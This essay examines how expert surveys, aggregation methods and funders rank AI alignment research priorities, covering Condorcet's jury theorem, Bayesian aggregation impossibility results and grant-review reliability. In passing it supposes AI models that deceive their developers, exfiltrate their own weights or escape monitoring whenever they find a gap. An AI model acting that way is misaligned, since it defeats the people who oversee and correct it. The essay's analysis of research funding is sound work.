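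Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues, using a different method, had found the same pattern in security engineering. Their respondents rated confidential computing 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability, and rated preventing a model from exfiltrating its own weights 4.00 and 2.75. Separate groups of experts therefore told funders that some valuable security work needs more than a small grant. The groups had some contacts in common, but their agreement is still better evidence than the exact order of either list.

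### Rankings of risks, and signs of use

In the largest recent exercise, experts ranked risks rather than research. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people typically answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers between rounds. They judged how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable and who should be responsible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that they gave five kinds of risk a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with practical precautions. These included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

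*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did not cover how well any countermeasure would work, so its results don't show where research money would do the most good. Money might do more good on a smaller risk with a cheap solution than on a large one with no promising research. The study therefore recommends a separate Delphi study of countermeasures. Its experts disagreed more about misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no historical record from which to estimate a probability. If repeated rounds don't settle a dispute, the study suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together.

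O'Brien and colleagues hoped to update their survey continuously, but no second edition seems to have appeared. It is also unclear whether any funder has acted on the first. When they presented the survey in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, they said only that the rankings "may support" decisions about resources.

Funders already favoured some of the top-ranked areas before the survey came out, so later grants for those areas would not settle whether the ranking influenced funding. Open Philanthropy, for example, had awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks and invited proposals for a $40 million programme on 21 topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It would be clearer evidence if a funder started supporting an area it had previously ignored and gave the ranking as its reason.

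## Does an average over conflicting threat models mean anything?

Circuit analysis received a lukewarm average in the 2025 expert survey, but respondents were split between supporters and sceptics. A critic might call such an average meaningless because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the answers, or because it depends on whom the organisers happened to ask and hardly at all on what anyone knows about the projects.

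### An order that depends on the scale

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers can represent things, has an exact test for whether a statement depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes a definition under which a statement is meaningful if its truth doesn't change when we replace every scale in it with another legitimate one. For example, it is meaningless to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. But it is meaningful to say that the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 15°C, because in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

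Whether one set of numbers can legitimately replace another depends on what the numbers represent. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which replacements they allow. Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, so only the unit is arbitrary. Answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" have an order but no unit, so any increasing series of numbers represents them equally well.

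Suppose three experts give one research area 4, 4 and 4, and another area 5, 3 and 3. The first area has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. If the organisers had written 7 instead of 5 for "strongly agree", the same answers would have given the second area the higher mean, 4.33. The claim that the first area has the higher mean is therefore meaningless by the strict definition. The claim that it has the higher median is meaningful, because the middle answers, 4 and 3, stay in that order on every rising scale. But a committee that used medians would ignore how strongly one expert supported the second area.

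Some differences between means also hold on any scale that gives higher ratings larger numbers. In the 2025 survey, detecting latent abilities has a higher mean importance than circuit analysis on every such scale, but it falls below verifiable system design on the scale that Gekker and colleagues used for security projects.

Dzhafarov objects that we can rewrite any unambiguous statement that fails the test so that it passes, by spelling out the constants that depend on the scale. For example, the claim that one area leads when the five answers count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is either true or false. But a funder then needs a reason to care about those numbers. Organisers could provide one by asking experts to estimate how much each project would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. Zero would mean no effect and a doubled figure would mean a doubled effect, so comparing means would make sense.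 The experts' threat models would still affect their estimates.

### An order that depends on the panel

Suppose experts do give estimates of this kind, and agree about what three projects would achieve under each of two threat models. In model D, AI systems deceive their developers. In model M, people misuse obedient systems. Exactly one model is right. One camp of experts gives D a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1.

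| Project | Worth under D | Worth under M | First camp expects | Second camp expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each panel member ranks the projects, and a project gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. If 60 members come from the first camp and 40 from the second, P gets 120 points, R gets 100 and Q gets 80. If 40 come from the first camp and 60 from the second, Q gets 120, R gets 100 and P gets 80. The order has reversed, although the projects, the evidence and everyone's opinions are the same. Replacing just 11 first-camp members of the original panel with members of the second camp would put Q ahead of P.

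The members didn't disagree about the projects, so the order of the published list shows only which camp was larger. A funder who saw only the list would probably take it as information about the projects.

R's rank also depends on how many points each place earns. If the organisers instead award 3, 2 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the first panel puts R at the top with 200, ahead of P with 180 and Q with 120. Yet R is never the best choice, because P is worth more than R's 4 if the probability of D is above 0.4, and Q is worth more than 4 if it is below 0.6. If the committee averages the members' expected values, P gets 5.8, Q gets 4.2 and R comes last with 4.0.

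The number of researchers who hold a view can still be informative. If 90 of 100 researchers started out undecided, studied the question separately and came to believe D, a funder should take that seriously. The same majority would mean much less if the organisers had invited mostly people from institutions founded to work on D. In any panel of alignment researchers, the mix of threat models partly reflects who entered the field and which work journals and funders already favoured.

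### When more judges help

The mathematical case for trusting large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. It has these conditions:

- The group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one answer is correct.
- Every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- Whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are.

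Condorcet showed that if the members of a group vote independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's probability of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

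Voters can fail the independence condition without speaking to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, people who share evidence, concepts and methods tend to be wrong together. Alignment researchers study the same few families of models and read many of the same papers. Suppose their shared evidence points the right way 80 per cent of the time, and each researcher is right with probability 0.7 when it does and 0.3 when it misleads. Each researcher is then right 62 per cent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, Condorcet's theorem would imply that the majority of a large panel is almost certain to be right. With shared evidence, the majority's reliability approaches only 80 per cent as the panel grows, because the majority will almost always be wrong when the evidence misleads.

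Similarly, the mean of numerical estimates converges on the true value as more are added, provided the estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions the assumption that people are correct on average. Averaging removes random errors, but not an error that most of a panel shares. The average probability assigned to D is 0.58 if 60 per cent of the panel comes from the first camp and 0.42 if 40 per cent does, whatever the panel's size.

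Jury theorems also assume that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. The question of whether a lie detector catches 95 per cent of a new model's lies will have such an answer, and researchers who forecast it can learn from their mistakes. The question of which of two projects would do more to prevent an AI takeover presumably has one too, but nobody may ever observe it, so we can't check whether alignment researchers are right about such questions more than half the time. Whether preventing future extinction matters more than preventing abuse today is harder still, because philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers.

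### Agreement for opposite reasons

In the panel example, the camps agreed on the value of every outcome and disagreed only about probabilities. Now suppose they disagree about values too. A proposed project would give AI companies a tool for overriding any decision their models make. Both camps expect that if models turn out to be deceptive, companies will use the tool to keep running models they can't trust, and that if models are honest, companies will gain tighter control over systems that didn't need it.

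Compared with having no tool, the first camp values the tool at +1 if models deceive. If models are honest, it values the tool at −2, because it thinks the tool would give companies too much power. It puts the probability of deception at 0.9, so its expected value for the tool is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7.

The second camp wants companies to shut deceptive models down, so if models are deceptive, it values a tool for managing them at −2. If models are honest, the tool would help correct their mistakes, so the camp values it at +1. The camp puts the probability of deception at 0.1, which gives the tool an expected value of 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.7.

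Everyone votes for the tool. But if the camps shared a probability *p* of deception, their values would add up to

(*p* − 2(1 − *p*)) + (−2*p* + (1 − *p*)) = −1

whatever *p* was. The first camp supports the tool only if *p* is above two thirds, and the second only if it is below one third, so no shared probability would lead both to support it. Anywhere between one third and two thirds, both would oppose it.

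Mongin (2015) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike their country's way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign products and ideas to end it. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge if the people agree.

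Mongin argued that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. A preference alone is not a reason for an outsider to act, although the considerations behind it may be. Here those considerations conflict, and the organisation would need some further principle to choose between them. He did not conclude that it should refuse to build, or assume that anyone was irrational.

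Funders consult a ranking to find out which research would reduce risk. The unanimous vote for the tool does little to help them, because at least one camp must be badly wrong about the probability of deception. A field may well be entitled to settle its priorities by vote, but that is a question of democratic legitimacy, which Mongin treated separately.

Spurious unanimity is also easy to produce. Mongin showed that in the standard theory of rational choice, two people who assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases. But the theory covers every conceivable option, while a committee sees only proposed projects, so we can't infer from his result how often this happens in alignment.

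People with different fears can also genuinely agree. Both camps in the panel example think project R is better than nothing, and would still think so if they swapped probabilities, because R is worth 4 under either threat model. The organisers of the 2025 survey didn't ask about threat models, so we can't tell from their data which of the agreements they found are like R and which are like the tool.

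### What the impossibility results rule out

A committee might try to act as a single rational adviser by settling on one set of probabilities and one set of values, then recommending whatever they imply. Economists have proved that it generally can't do this and also respect every unanimous preference, unless it adopts the views of one member.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, assumed the following:

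- Each member has probabilities and values, and so does the group, which chooses the option with the highest expected value.
- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values.
- If all members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another available one.

They proved that the group's probabilities must then always be those of one particular member, a dictator.

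Hylland and Zeckhauser looked for a rule that would work for any set of opinions, whereas Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered one fixed set. He required both the group and each member to satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which imply that each acts as if maximising expected value with its own probabilities. He also assumed that either the members' probabilities or their values are affinely independent. For probabilities, this means that no member's probabilities equal a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to 1. Two people's probabilities meet this condition whenever they differ.

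What follows depends on how much unanimity the group has to respect:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group | The group takes over one member's probabilities or one member's values |
| If everyone strictly prefers an option, so does the group, and members have some minimum of agreement | The same |
| The group must also side with members who strictly prefer an option when everyone else is indifferent, and members have some minimum of agreement | No such group preference exists, with one exception |

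As an exception, people can still form a group preference if their probabilities are independent but their values are identical, or if their values are independent but their probabilities are identical. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, noted that other solutions may exist without affine independence. This may matter in a large field, where some researchers' views may be close to blends of their colleagues' views, but a lack of affine independence doesn't guarantee a solution that anyone would want.

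The tool illustrates why compromise fails. Suppose the group gives the first camp's values a weight of *w* and the second camp's a weight of 1 − *w*, and puts the probability of deception at *q*, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. It then expects the tool to be worth

*w*(3*q* − 2) + (1 − *w*)(1 − 3*q*).

With equal weights this is always −0.5, so the group rejects a tool that everyone supports. To accept it for the first camp's reasons, the group has to put *q* above two thirds and *w* above about 0.71. If each camp would lose 8 instead of 2 in the case it dislikes, both still expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = +0.1 and vote yes. To agree with them, the group would have to raise *q* above 0.88 and *w* above 0.98, or side almost entirely with the second camp instead. The closer a project is to the limit of what each camp will accept, the less room the group has for compromise.

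A committee can still publish a list, since any points system will produce one, but these theorems mean that a funder can't generally read it as the advice of one rational person whose views fairly represent everybody's. According to Mongin, most writers respond by still requiring the group to be coherent but no longer requiring it to respect every unanimous preference. He pointed out that they still need to explain why a group should meet the same standards of rationality as a person. A funder has a practical reason to meet them, because without coherent priorities it could pay for two projects that undo each other's effects. Giving up some unanimous preferences does it less harm, if those are the spurious ones.

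### Pooling beliefs

A committee whose members have the same values can pool their probabilities without running into this impossibility. In the panel example, everyone agrees on how much each project is worth under each threat model, so the committee can give D the average probability of 0.58 and calculate expected values of 5.8 for P, 4.2 for Q and 4.0 for R. These equal the averages of the members' own expected values, so if every member expects more from one project than another, the committee does too.

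Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, found a way to average when people differ in their values as well as their beliefs. They imagined two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six. Each thinks his chance is at least 85 per cent. They can't both be right, and Gilboa and colleagues saw no reason for society to endorse the duel just because both men want it.

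They therefore required the group to respect unanimity only between options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They proved that a group meets this condition if and only if its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values.

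Averaging therefore has a respectable justification even for people who disagree about both. But the theorem by Gilboa and colleagues doesn't determine the weights, so it can't help a committee choose between a 60–40 and a 40–60 panel. It even allows one member to have all the weight, and ruling out negative weights would require further conditions.

Adding up values raises the problem of arbitrary scales again. Savage's theory fixes a person's probabilities but leaves the zero and the unit of their values open. If we multiplied all the second camp's values by 10, it would vote as before but count ten times as much in the sum. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, found axioms that only one method satisfies. That method averages the probabilities, rescales each person's values to the same range, and adds them up. In the original tool example, both camps' values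 already run from −2 to +1, so a group of one person from each camp would reject the tool under this method. Someone who thought the first camp had more at stake could still object to giving both the same range.

A committee doesn't have to settle on a single probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a result by Danan and colleagues for people and groups that hold sets of probabilities. They showed that if the group must respect unanimity when members' tastes over the relevant outcomes do not differ, each of the group's probabilities must be a blend of individual ones. In the panel example, a committee could keep the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. It could reject a project worth 3 under both threat models, because R is better at every probability in that range, but it would not say whether P was better than Q.

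Averages can also go wrong when new evidence arrives. Suppose the two camps have equal weight, and researchers observe something three times as likely under D as under M. By Bayes' rule, the first camp's probability for D rises from 0.9 to about 0.96 and the second camp's from 0.1 to 0.25, for an average of about 0.61. But if the committee averages first, the same evidence raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.75. The result depends on whether the committee averages before or after updating, which would be a problem if it revised its advice every year.

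Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, showed how to avoid this by pooling probabilities geometrically. The group raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this gives 0.5 before the evidence and 0.75 after it, whether the committee pools first or updates first. However, if any member with nonzero weight gives a threat model zero probability, the group must do the same. Some experts call loss of control implausible, so organisers would have to discourage answers of exactly zero.

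Dietrich also objected that people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. Ana and Ben, the two invented researchers who feared different disasters, both put the total probability of disaster at 10 per cent. Gilboa and colleagues would count their agreement about any choice that depended only on whether some disaster happened. But if new evidence ruled out an AI takeover, Ana's estimate would fall to about 2 per cent and Ben's to about 8, and they might no longer agree on the choice. Dietrich's own condition requires the group to respect unanimity only when members agree about the probability of every event.

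### Could discussion bring the camps together?

Discussion can do better than any average, because the members may know different things. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 per cent. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even.

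If both drew white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10 per cent and the average is also 10 per cent. But anyone who had drawn black would have answered 90 per cent, so the observer can infer that both balls were white and the number is certainly even. The two people can work this out too once they hear each other's answers.

Something similar could happen in alignment. An engineer at one company might know that its models try to escape monitoring whenever they find a gap, while a security researcher at another might know of a gap in monitoring that nearly all companies share. Each might think a serious incident unlikely until they talked to each other. Companies keep much of this information secret, so a panel's averages may leave out the facts that matter most in combination.

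The organisers of health research rankings keep their scorers apart so that one person's mistake doesn't spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges this danger but argues that discussion usually improves people's judgements, because they learn from one another's sources. Discussion also makes their votes more alike, so organisers should collect private estimates before and after it to find out how much of the final agreement already existed.

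Discussion may not resolve the disagreement about threat models. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities must be equal. But alignment researchers may not start from the same probabilities. They disagree, for instance, about how far results from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones.

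Even narrowing the disagreement could change a recommendation. If discussion moved the first camp's probability of deception from 0.9 to 0.6 and the second camp's from 0.1 to 0.4, each would expect the original tool to be worth −0.2. Both camps would then vote against the tool instead of for it, although their values hadn't changed and they still disagreed about which outcome was more likely.

Pooling probabilities suits loss-of-control research best. Someone who fears a sudden takeover and someone who fears that people will gradually lose their influence may think the two outcomes are about equally bad and disagree mainly about which is more likely. The average then means the risk reduction we should expect if we trust the panel's members in proportion to their weights. An average is much harder to interpret for projects that reduce one danger and increase another, such as training agents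 to obey their operators more reliably. People judge these projects differently partly because they disagree about how bad it would be for companies or governments to have the power such agents would give them.

A committee could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking members for their probabilities and their values in separate questions. Gilboa and colleagues cite a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which all the experts prefer one option, but another comes out ahead when the decision maker averages their probabilities and values separately. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide, but a committee that followed him would sometimes have to reject a project that all its members had voted for.

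## Would a ranking mislead funders more than having none?

A funder with a carefully pooled ranking can still spend badly. They may read too much into small differences in score, fund the top few items without asking how they fit together, or overlook work that only a minority of experts wanted. If several funders use the same list, they may all make the same mistakes. But funders without a ranking still have to choose, and they may choose worse.

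### How much is in a score?

O'Brien and colleagues published promise scores to two decimal places, although many areas had only a few raters. To judge how far to trust small differences between these scores, a funder needs to know whether other reviewers would have given similar ones.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues reproduced the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications. NIH had eventually funded all 25, some only after revision, so the study didn't test whether reviewers could tell good proposals from hopeless ones.

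In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where many alignment researchers publish, sent 166 papers from across the whole range of quality to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about 26 per cent of them, compared with about 35 per cent if both had accepted papers at random at the conference's usual rate. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence went back to the 2014 submissions and found that higher reviewer scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, but did not predict citations among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting the best ones.

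Scores are more informative across large numbers of grants. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants and found that projects with better scores led to more publications and citations, even after accounting for the applicants' earlier records. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations.

These studies suggest that a funder can use a ranking to avoid the lowest-ranked projects but should give little weight to the order near the top. They measured later citations and agreement among reviewers, neither of which would show whether an alignment project had made a catastrophe less likely.

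### Buying from the top

Even an exact ranking of single projects can be a bad guide to funding several. In the example of the two camps, project P is valuable only if AI systems deceive their developers (model D), Q is valuable only if people misuse obedient systems (model M), and R is worth a little under either model. The panel with 60 members from the first camp and 40 from the second ranked P first, R second and Q last. A funder who can afford two projects and follows this ranking funds P and R.

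| Purchase | Worth under D | Worth under M |
|---|---|---|
| P and R | 14 | 4 |
| P and Q | 10 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability of D, then P and R together are worth 4 + 10*p* on average, while P and Q are always worth 10. P and R are the better purchase only if *p* is above 0.6. The panel's average probability was 0.58, which makes P and R worth 9.8. Based on that average, the funder should skip R, which ranked second, and buy Q, which ranked last, along with P.

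The points system causes part of this trouble, because R earns points as everyone's second choice. Ranking by expected value would solve the problem here by putting Q ahead of R, but it would not do so in every case. With 70 members from the first camp and 30 from the second, the average probability of D is 0.66, and the order by expected value is P, R, Q. P and R together are worth 10.6 points on average, compared with 10 for P and Q. A funder might still choose P and Q, giving up 0.6 points on average to avoid being left with only 4 if people's misuse turned out to be the real danger. No list of single projects can show this, since Q's value as insurance depends on the funder already having P.

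The top of the 2025 survey has a similar weakness, because its first five areas all mainly provide warnings. If companies ignored the warnings, all five would lose much of their value at once, and a funder who had backed all five would have few remedies.

Decadal committees correct for this before they publish. According to the National Academies, they take the panels' lists and try to strike a balance across fields and mission sizes, and among basic research, work for society's needs and new technology. An astronomy agency therefore receives a programme whose parts have been considered together. The respondents to the 2025 survey scored each area separately, and nobody then asked which areas belonged together.

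### When many funders read one list

Suppose ten funders have $2 million each, and the project at the top of a public list can make good use of $5 million. If each funder independently gives everything to the top project, it receives $20 million and the second project gets nothing. The top project could also end up underfunded. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for charitable funders, points out that donors often prefer to go last, because they can keep their money for other things if somebody else pays. A donor who sees a project at the top of a well-known list may assume that somebody else will fund it.

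Small differences in scores can lead to large differences in funding. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one, despite nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those who had missed out applied less often. Alignment researchers could likewise abandon an area ranked twelfth, even though different raters might have ranked it fourth.

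A ranking could also underrate unusual ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues report that 142 researchers rated 15 medical research proposals and gave the most novel ones lower scores. Those proposals may have deserved their scores, but the result is still a reason to expect new agendas to do worse in a community ranking than established ones of the same quality.

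Astronomers accept some of this harm. The National Academies acknowledge that vocal minorities sometimes think a survey has undervalued their science, but still want the community to unite in support of the published programme. But if a minority of alignment researchers is right about the main danger, leaving them without money for a decade could do much more harm.

### The case for ranking

The astronomer John Bahcall, who chaired the survey for the 1990s, wrote in *Prioritizing Science* that if astronomers did not set their own priorities, agencies and members of Congress would do it for them, and do it "less well". He thought that having to persuade colleagues in other specialties had also improved the projects and widened their support. His committee endorsed only about one in ten of the initiatives it studied.

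Telescopes in space and on the ground were among the hardest to compare, and agency officials had not wanted them in the same list, because a good project at one agency might then have to wait for a badly run one at another. The committee combined them anyway. Bahcall knew of no project that suffered as a result, and believed the combined list had earned the survey more credibility with Congress and the White House budget office. He was an interested party, but his account does show experts making a comparison that their clients thought unwise, and the clients using it.

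Bahcall also thought that another committee of experts would have chosen similar priorities if it had spent a year comparing the options. Nobody tested this, and the NeurIPS experiment gives some reason for doubt, although conference reviewers spend only hours on a paper. Bahcall attributed much of his survey's success to astronomers' respect for the committee. He had spent months asking hundreds of them which colleagues' judgement they trusted, and the same names kept coming up. A chair who asked alignment researchers the same question might hear different names from each camp.

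O'Brien and colleagues make the same kind of argument for alignment when they warn that money will otherwise follow fashion and the most visible laboratories. They could add that unreliable reviewers are a better argument for large panels than for no panel, because a funder who ignores a panel still relies on somebody's judgement. If the scores of two independent reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two panels of *n* reviewers have a correlation of

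*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores, *r*, is 0.3, the average scores of two panels of five would correlate at 0.68. A grant officer working alone has the reliability of one reviewer, 0.3, but may know much more about the project than a panel member does, which could make up the difference. Two panels drawn from the same pool could also agree and still share an error.

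### How alignment funders choose now

How strong this case is depends on what alignment funders do without a community ranking. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) runs the largest philanthropic programme with published figures. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

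A few people make these funding decisions, and they make them quickly. A typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving agreed to give $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety 12 days after first discussing it with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant equals almost half of what the programme committed in 2025.

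Coefficient Giving has a serious reason to make grants quickly. It thinks AI could transform society within a few years, and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same money in two years. A decadal survey of the usual length could take up much of those few years. But the fewer people who approve a grant, the more a funder depends on those people being right about the threat.

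The staff of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team are better informed than the outsiders Bahcall feared. Jake Mendel, one of its programme officers, used to do research at Apollo Research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a training placement there, the team's work includes interviewing outside experts and assessing a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are nearly the same questions that O'Brien and colleagues asked, plus neglectedness, which is a useful addition. But the funder's staff decide whom to consult and how to interpret the answers.

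The staff also publish rankings of a kind. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) sorted 21 research areas into three bands. Eight had a star, marking the funder's favourites, and three had a dagger, meaning that proposals would face a high bar. The other ten had no mark. The areas with daggers included clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI and wholly new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people, both of which are hard to judge by measurable results.

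Open Philanthropy told readers that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important research. Most rankings are published with less honest descriptions. But in the same document, Open Philanthropy advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those marked with daggers and ideally choose one marked with a star. Researchers who needed money had a good reason to follow this advice, even if they disagreed with the ranking.

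Other funders leave more of the choice of research to applicants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project described two broad challenges and let researchers compete for grants. Schmidt Sciences also held an open competition through its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, with one tier for projects up to $1 million and another for projects from $1 million to more than $5 million. Thinking Machines, an AI company that had recently released open-weight models, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own service. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists directions the company finds promising and describes the list as "non-exhaustive on purpose". The first heading is about making models safer to release openly, which the company also needs for its products.

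Alignment funding already mostly follows funders' own priorities, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, has far more money than most of the others. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) puts Longview Philanthropy's 2025 grants at more than $60 million, about a sixth of Coefficient Giving's, and reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026. A community ranking might reduce the field's dependence on one funder's opinions, but only if smaller funders used it to find what the largest had missed. If they used it to confirm what the largest already favoured, funding would become more concentrated.

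Inexperienced funders have the most to gain from a ranking and are the most likely to misuse it. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. A donor who arrives with $50 million and no advisers would probably do better with the 2025 survey than with a list of famous laboratories, because the survey at least asked specialists what the work would achieve. An experienced grant officer may learn little from the order and more from the comments behind it. A precise-looking list could even do harm if the officer's colleagues or trustees began to demand reasons for every departure from it.

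### Asking the community for something else

Funders could ask for conditional rankings, each based on the assumption that one stated threat model is correct, instead of relying on a single ranking or their own judgement. Organisers would describe a few threat models, ask every expert to estimate what each project would achieve under each one, and publish a separate list for each threat model. In the example, all 100 panel members would agree that the order is P, R, Q under D and Q, R, P under M, so the rankings would no longer depend on which camp had more members.

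The funder then supplies the probabilities. A funder who thinks D is 70 per cent likely would value P at 7, R at 4 and Q at 3. The lists have to include the estimated values under each model, not just the order. If R were worth 8 instead of 4 under both models, both lists would keep the same order, but the funder should put R first.

Conditional rankings don't require a shared view of the threat, but they still require comparable projects and some agreement about what counts as success. They also require more work from experts. Respondents to the 2025 survey judged the importance of each area once, but with four threat models they would have had to do so four times. Some would have to reason carefully from a threat model they consider absurd, and might do it badly. Organisers would also need to allow negative estimates. Otherwise, a project that helped under one model and did damage under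 another would look merely useless under the second.

*A Call for AI Safety Research* comes close to a conditional ranking. Open Philanthropy said it was especially concerned about AI systems acquiring goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and told applicants it might ask how their proposals addressed its concerns. A reader who is worried about something else therefore knows to give its stars less weight. Readers of the 2025 survey can't make the same adjustment, because it asked about severe harm of any kind.

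Unranked lists require even less agreement, because experts need only decide that something deserves support. But such lists don't help a funder with too little money decide what to leave out. A funder could justify almost any choice from a list of 35 entries, like the one in the 2026 Singapore Consensus's guide for policymakers. Bands like Open Philanthropy's are a compromise. They can show which areas most experts want without suggesting that anyone knows whether the second is better than the seventh. Organisers still have to decide where to draw the lines between bands.

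A funder could also ask organisers to publish each project's full distribution of scores instead of the mean. Readers would then see directly that experts on circuit analysis were split, and a funder looking for neglected ideas could search for projects that a few people rated very highly and others disliked. Organisers wouldn't need consensus, because they would report disagreement rather than try to settle it. But the scores wouldn't explain the disagreement unless organisers also asked raters about their threat models. When only three specialists rate an area, readers learn little from the distribution, and publishing it may allow colleagues to guess who gave which score.

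### Dividing the money before the projects

If single projects are too small or too varied to compare, experts can advise on funding lines instead, as space scientists do for their cheaper missions. They would still have to decide how much money each line deserves, so they would face the disagreement about threats again in a simpler form.

Reviewers would also be as inconsistent as usual when choosing between proposals within each line. Some science funders acknowledge this problem. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, draws lots when its reviewers can't separate proposals of similar quality near the cut-off. Alignment funders could do the same after rejecting weak proposals, which the NeurIPS results suggest reviewers can recognise. Lots would be a poor way to award the few very large grants, where the funder can justify investigating for longer.

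Budgets for separate lines don't always hold. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. Besides a main track, it runs a Freedom Track, for work against concentrations of authority, and a Fairness Track, for work that helps disadvantaged people. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund expected Freedom Track evaluators to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million. Evaluators had often crossed the boundaries between tracks, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all tracks together.

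### Letting evaluators spend separately

The fund's main method goes further than any of these alternatives in doing without agreement. It doesn't ask its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to produce a common list. As described by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the procedure has four steps:

1. Each recommender states how much good further money would do for each applicant, as a function of how much the applicant has already received.
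2. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns at allocating money, and each one's share goes wherever it would do most good by that person's own figures.
3. The recommenders discuss their evaluations, voting on which topics to take up first. They revise their figures, and the algorithm runs again.
4. The funder states how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final grants.

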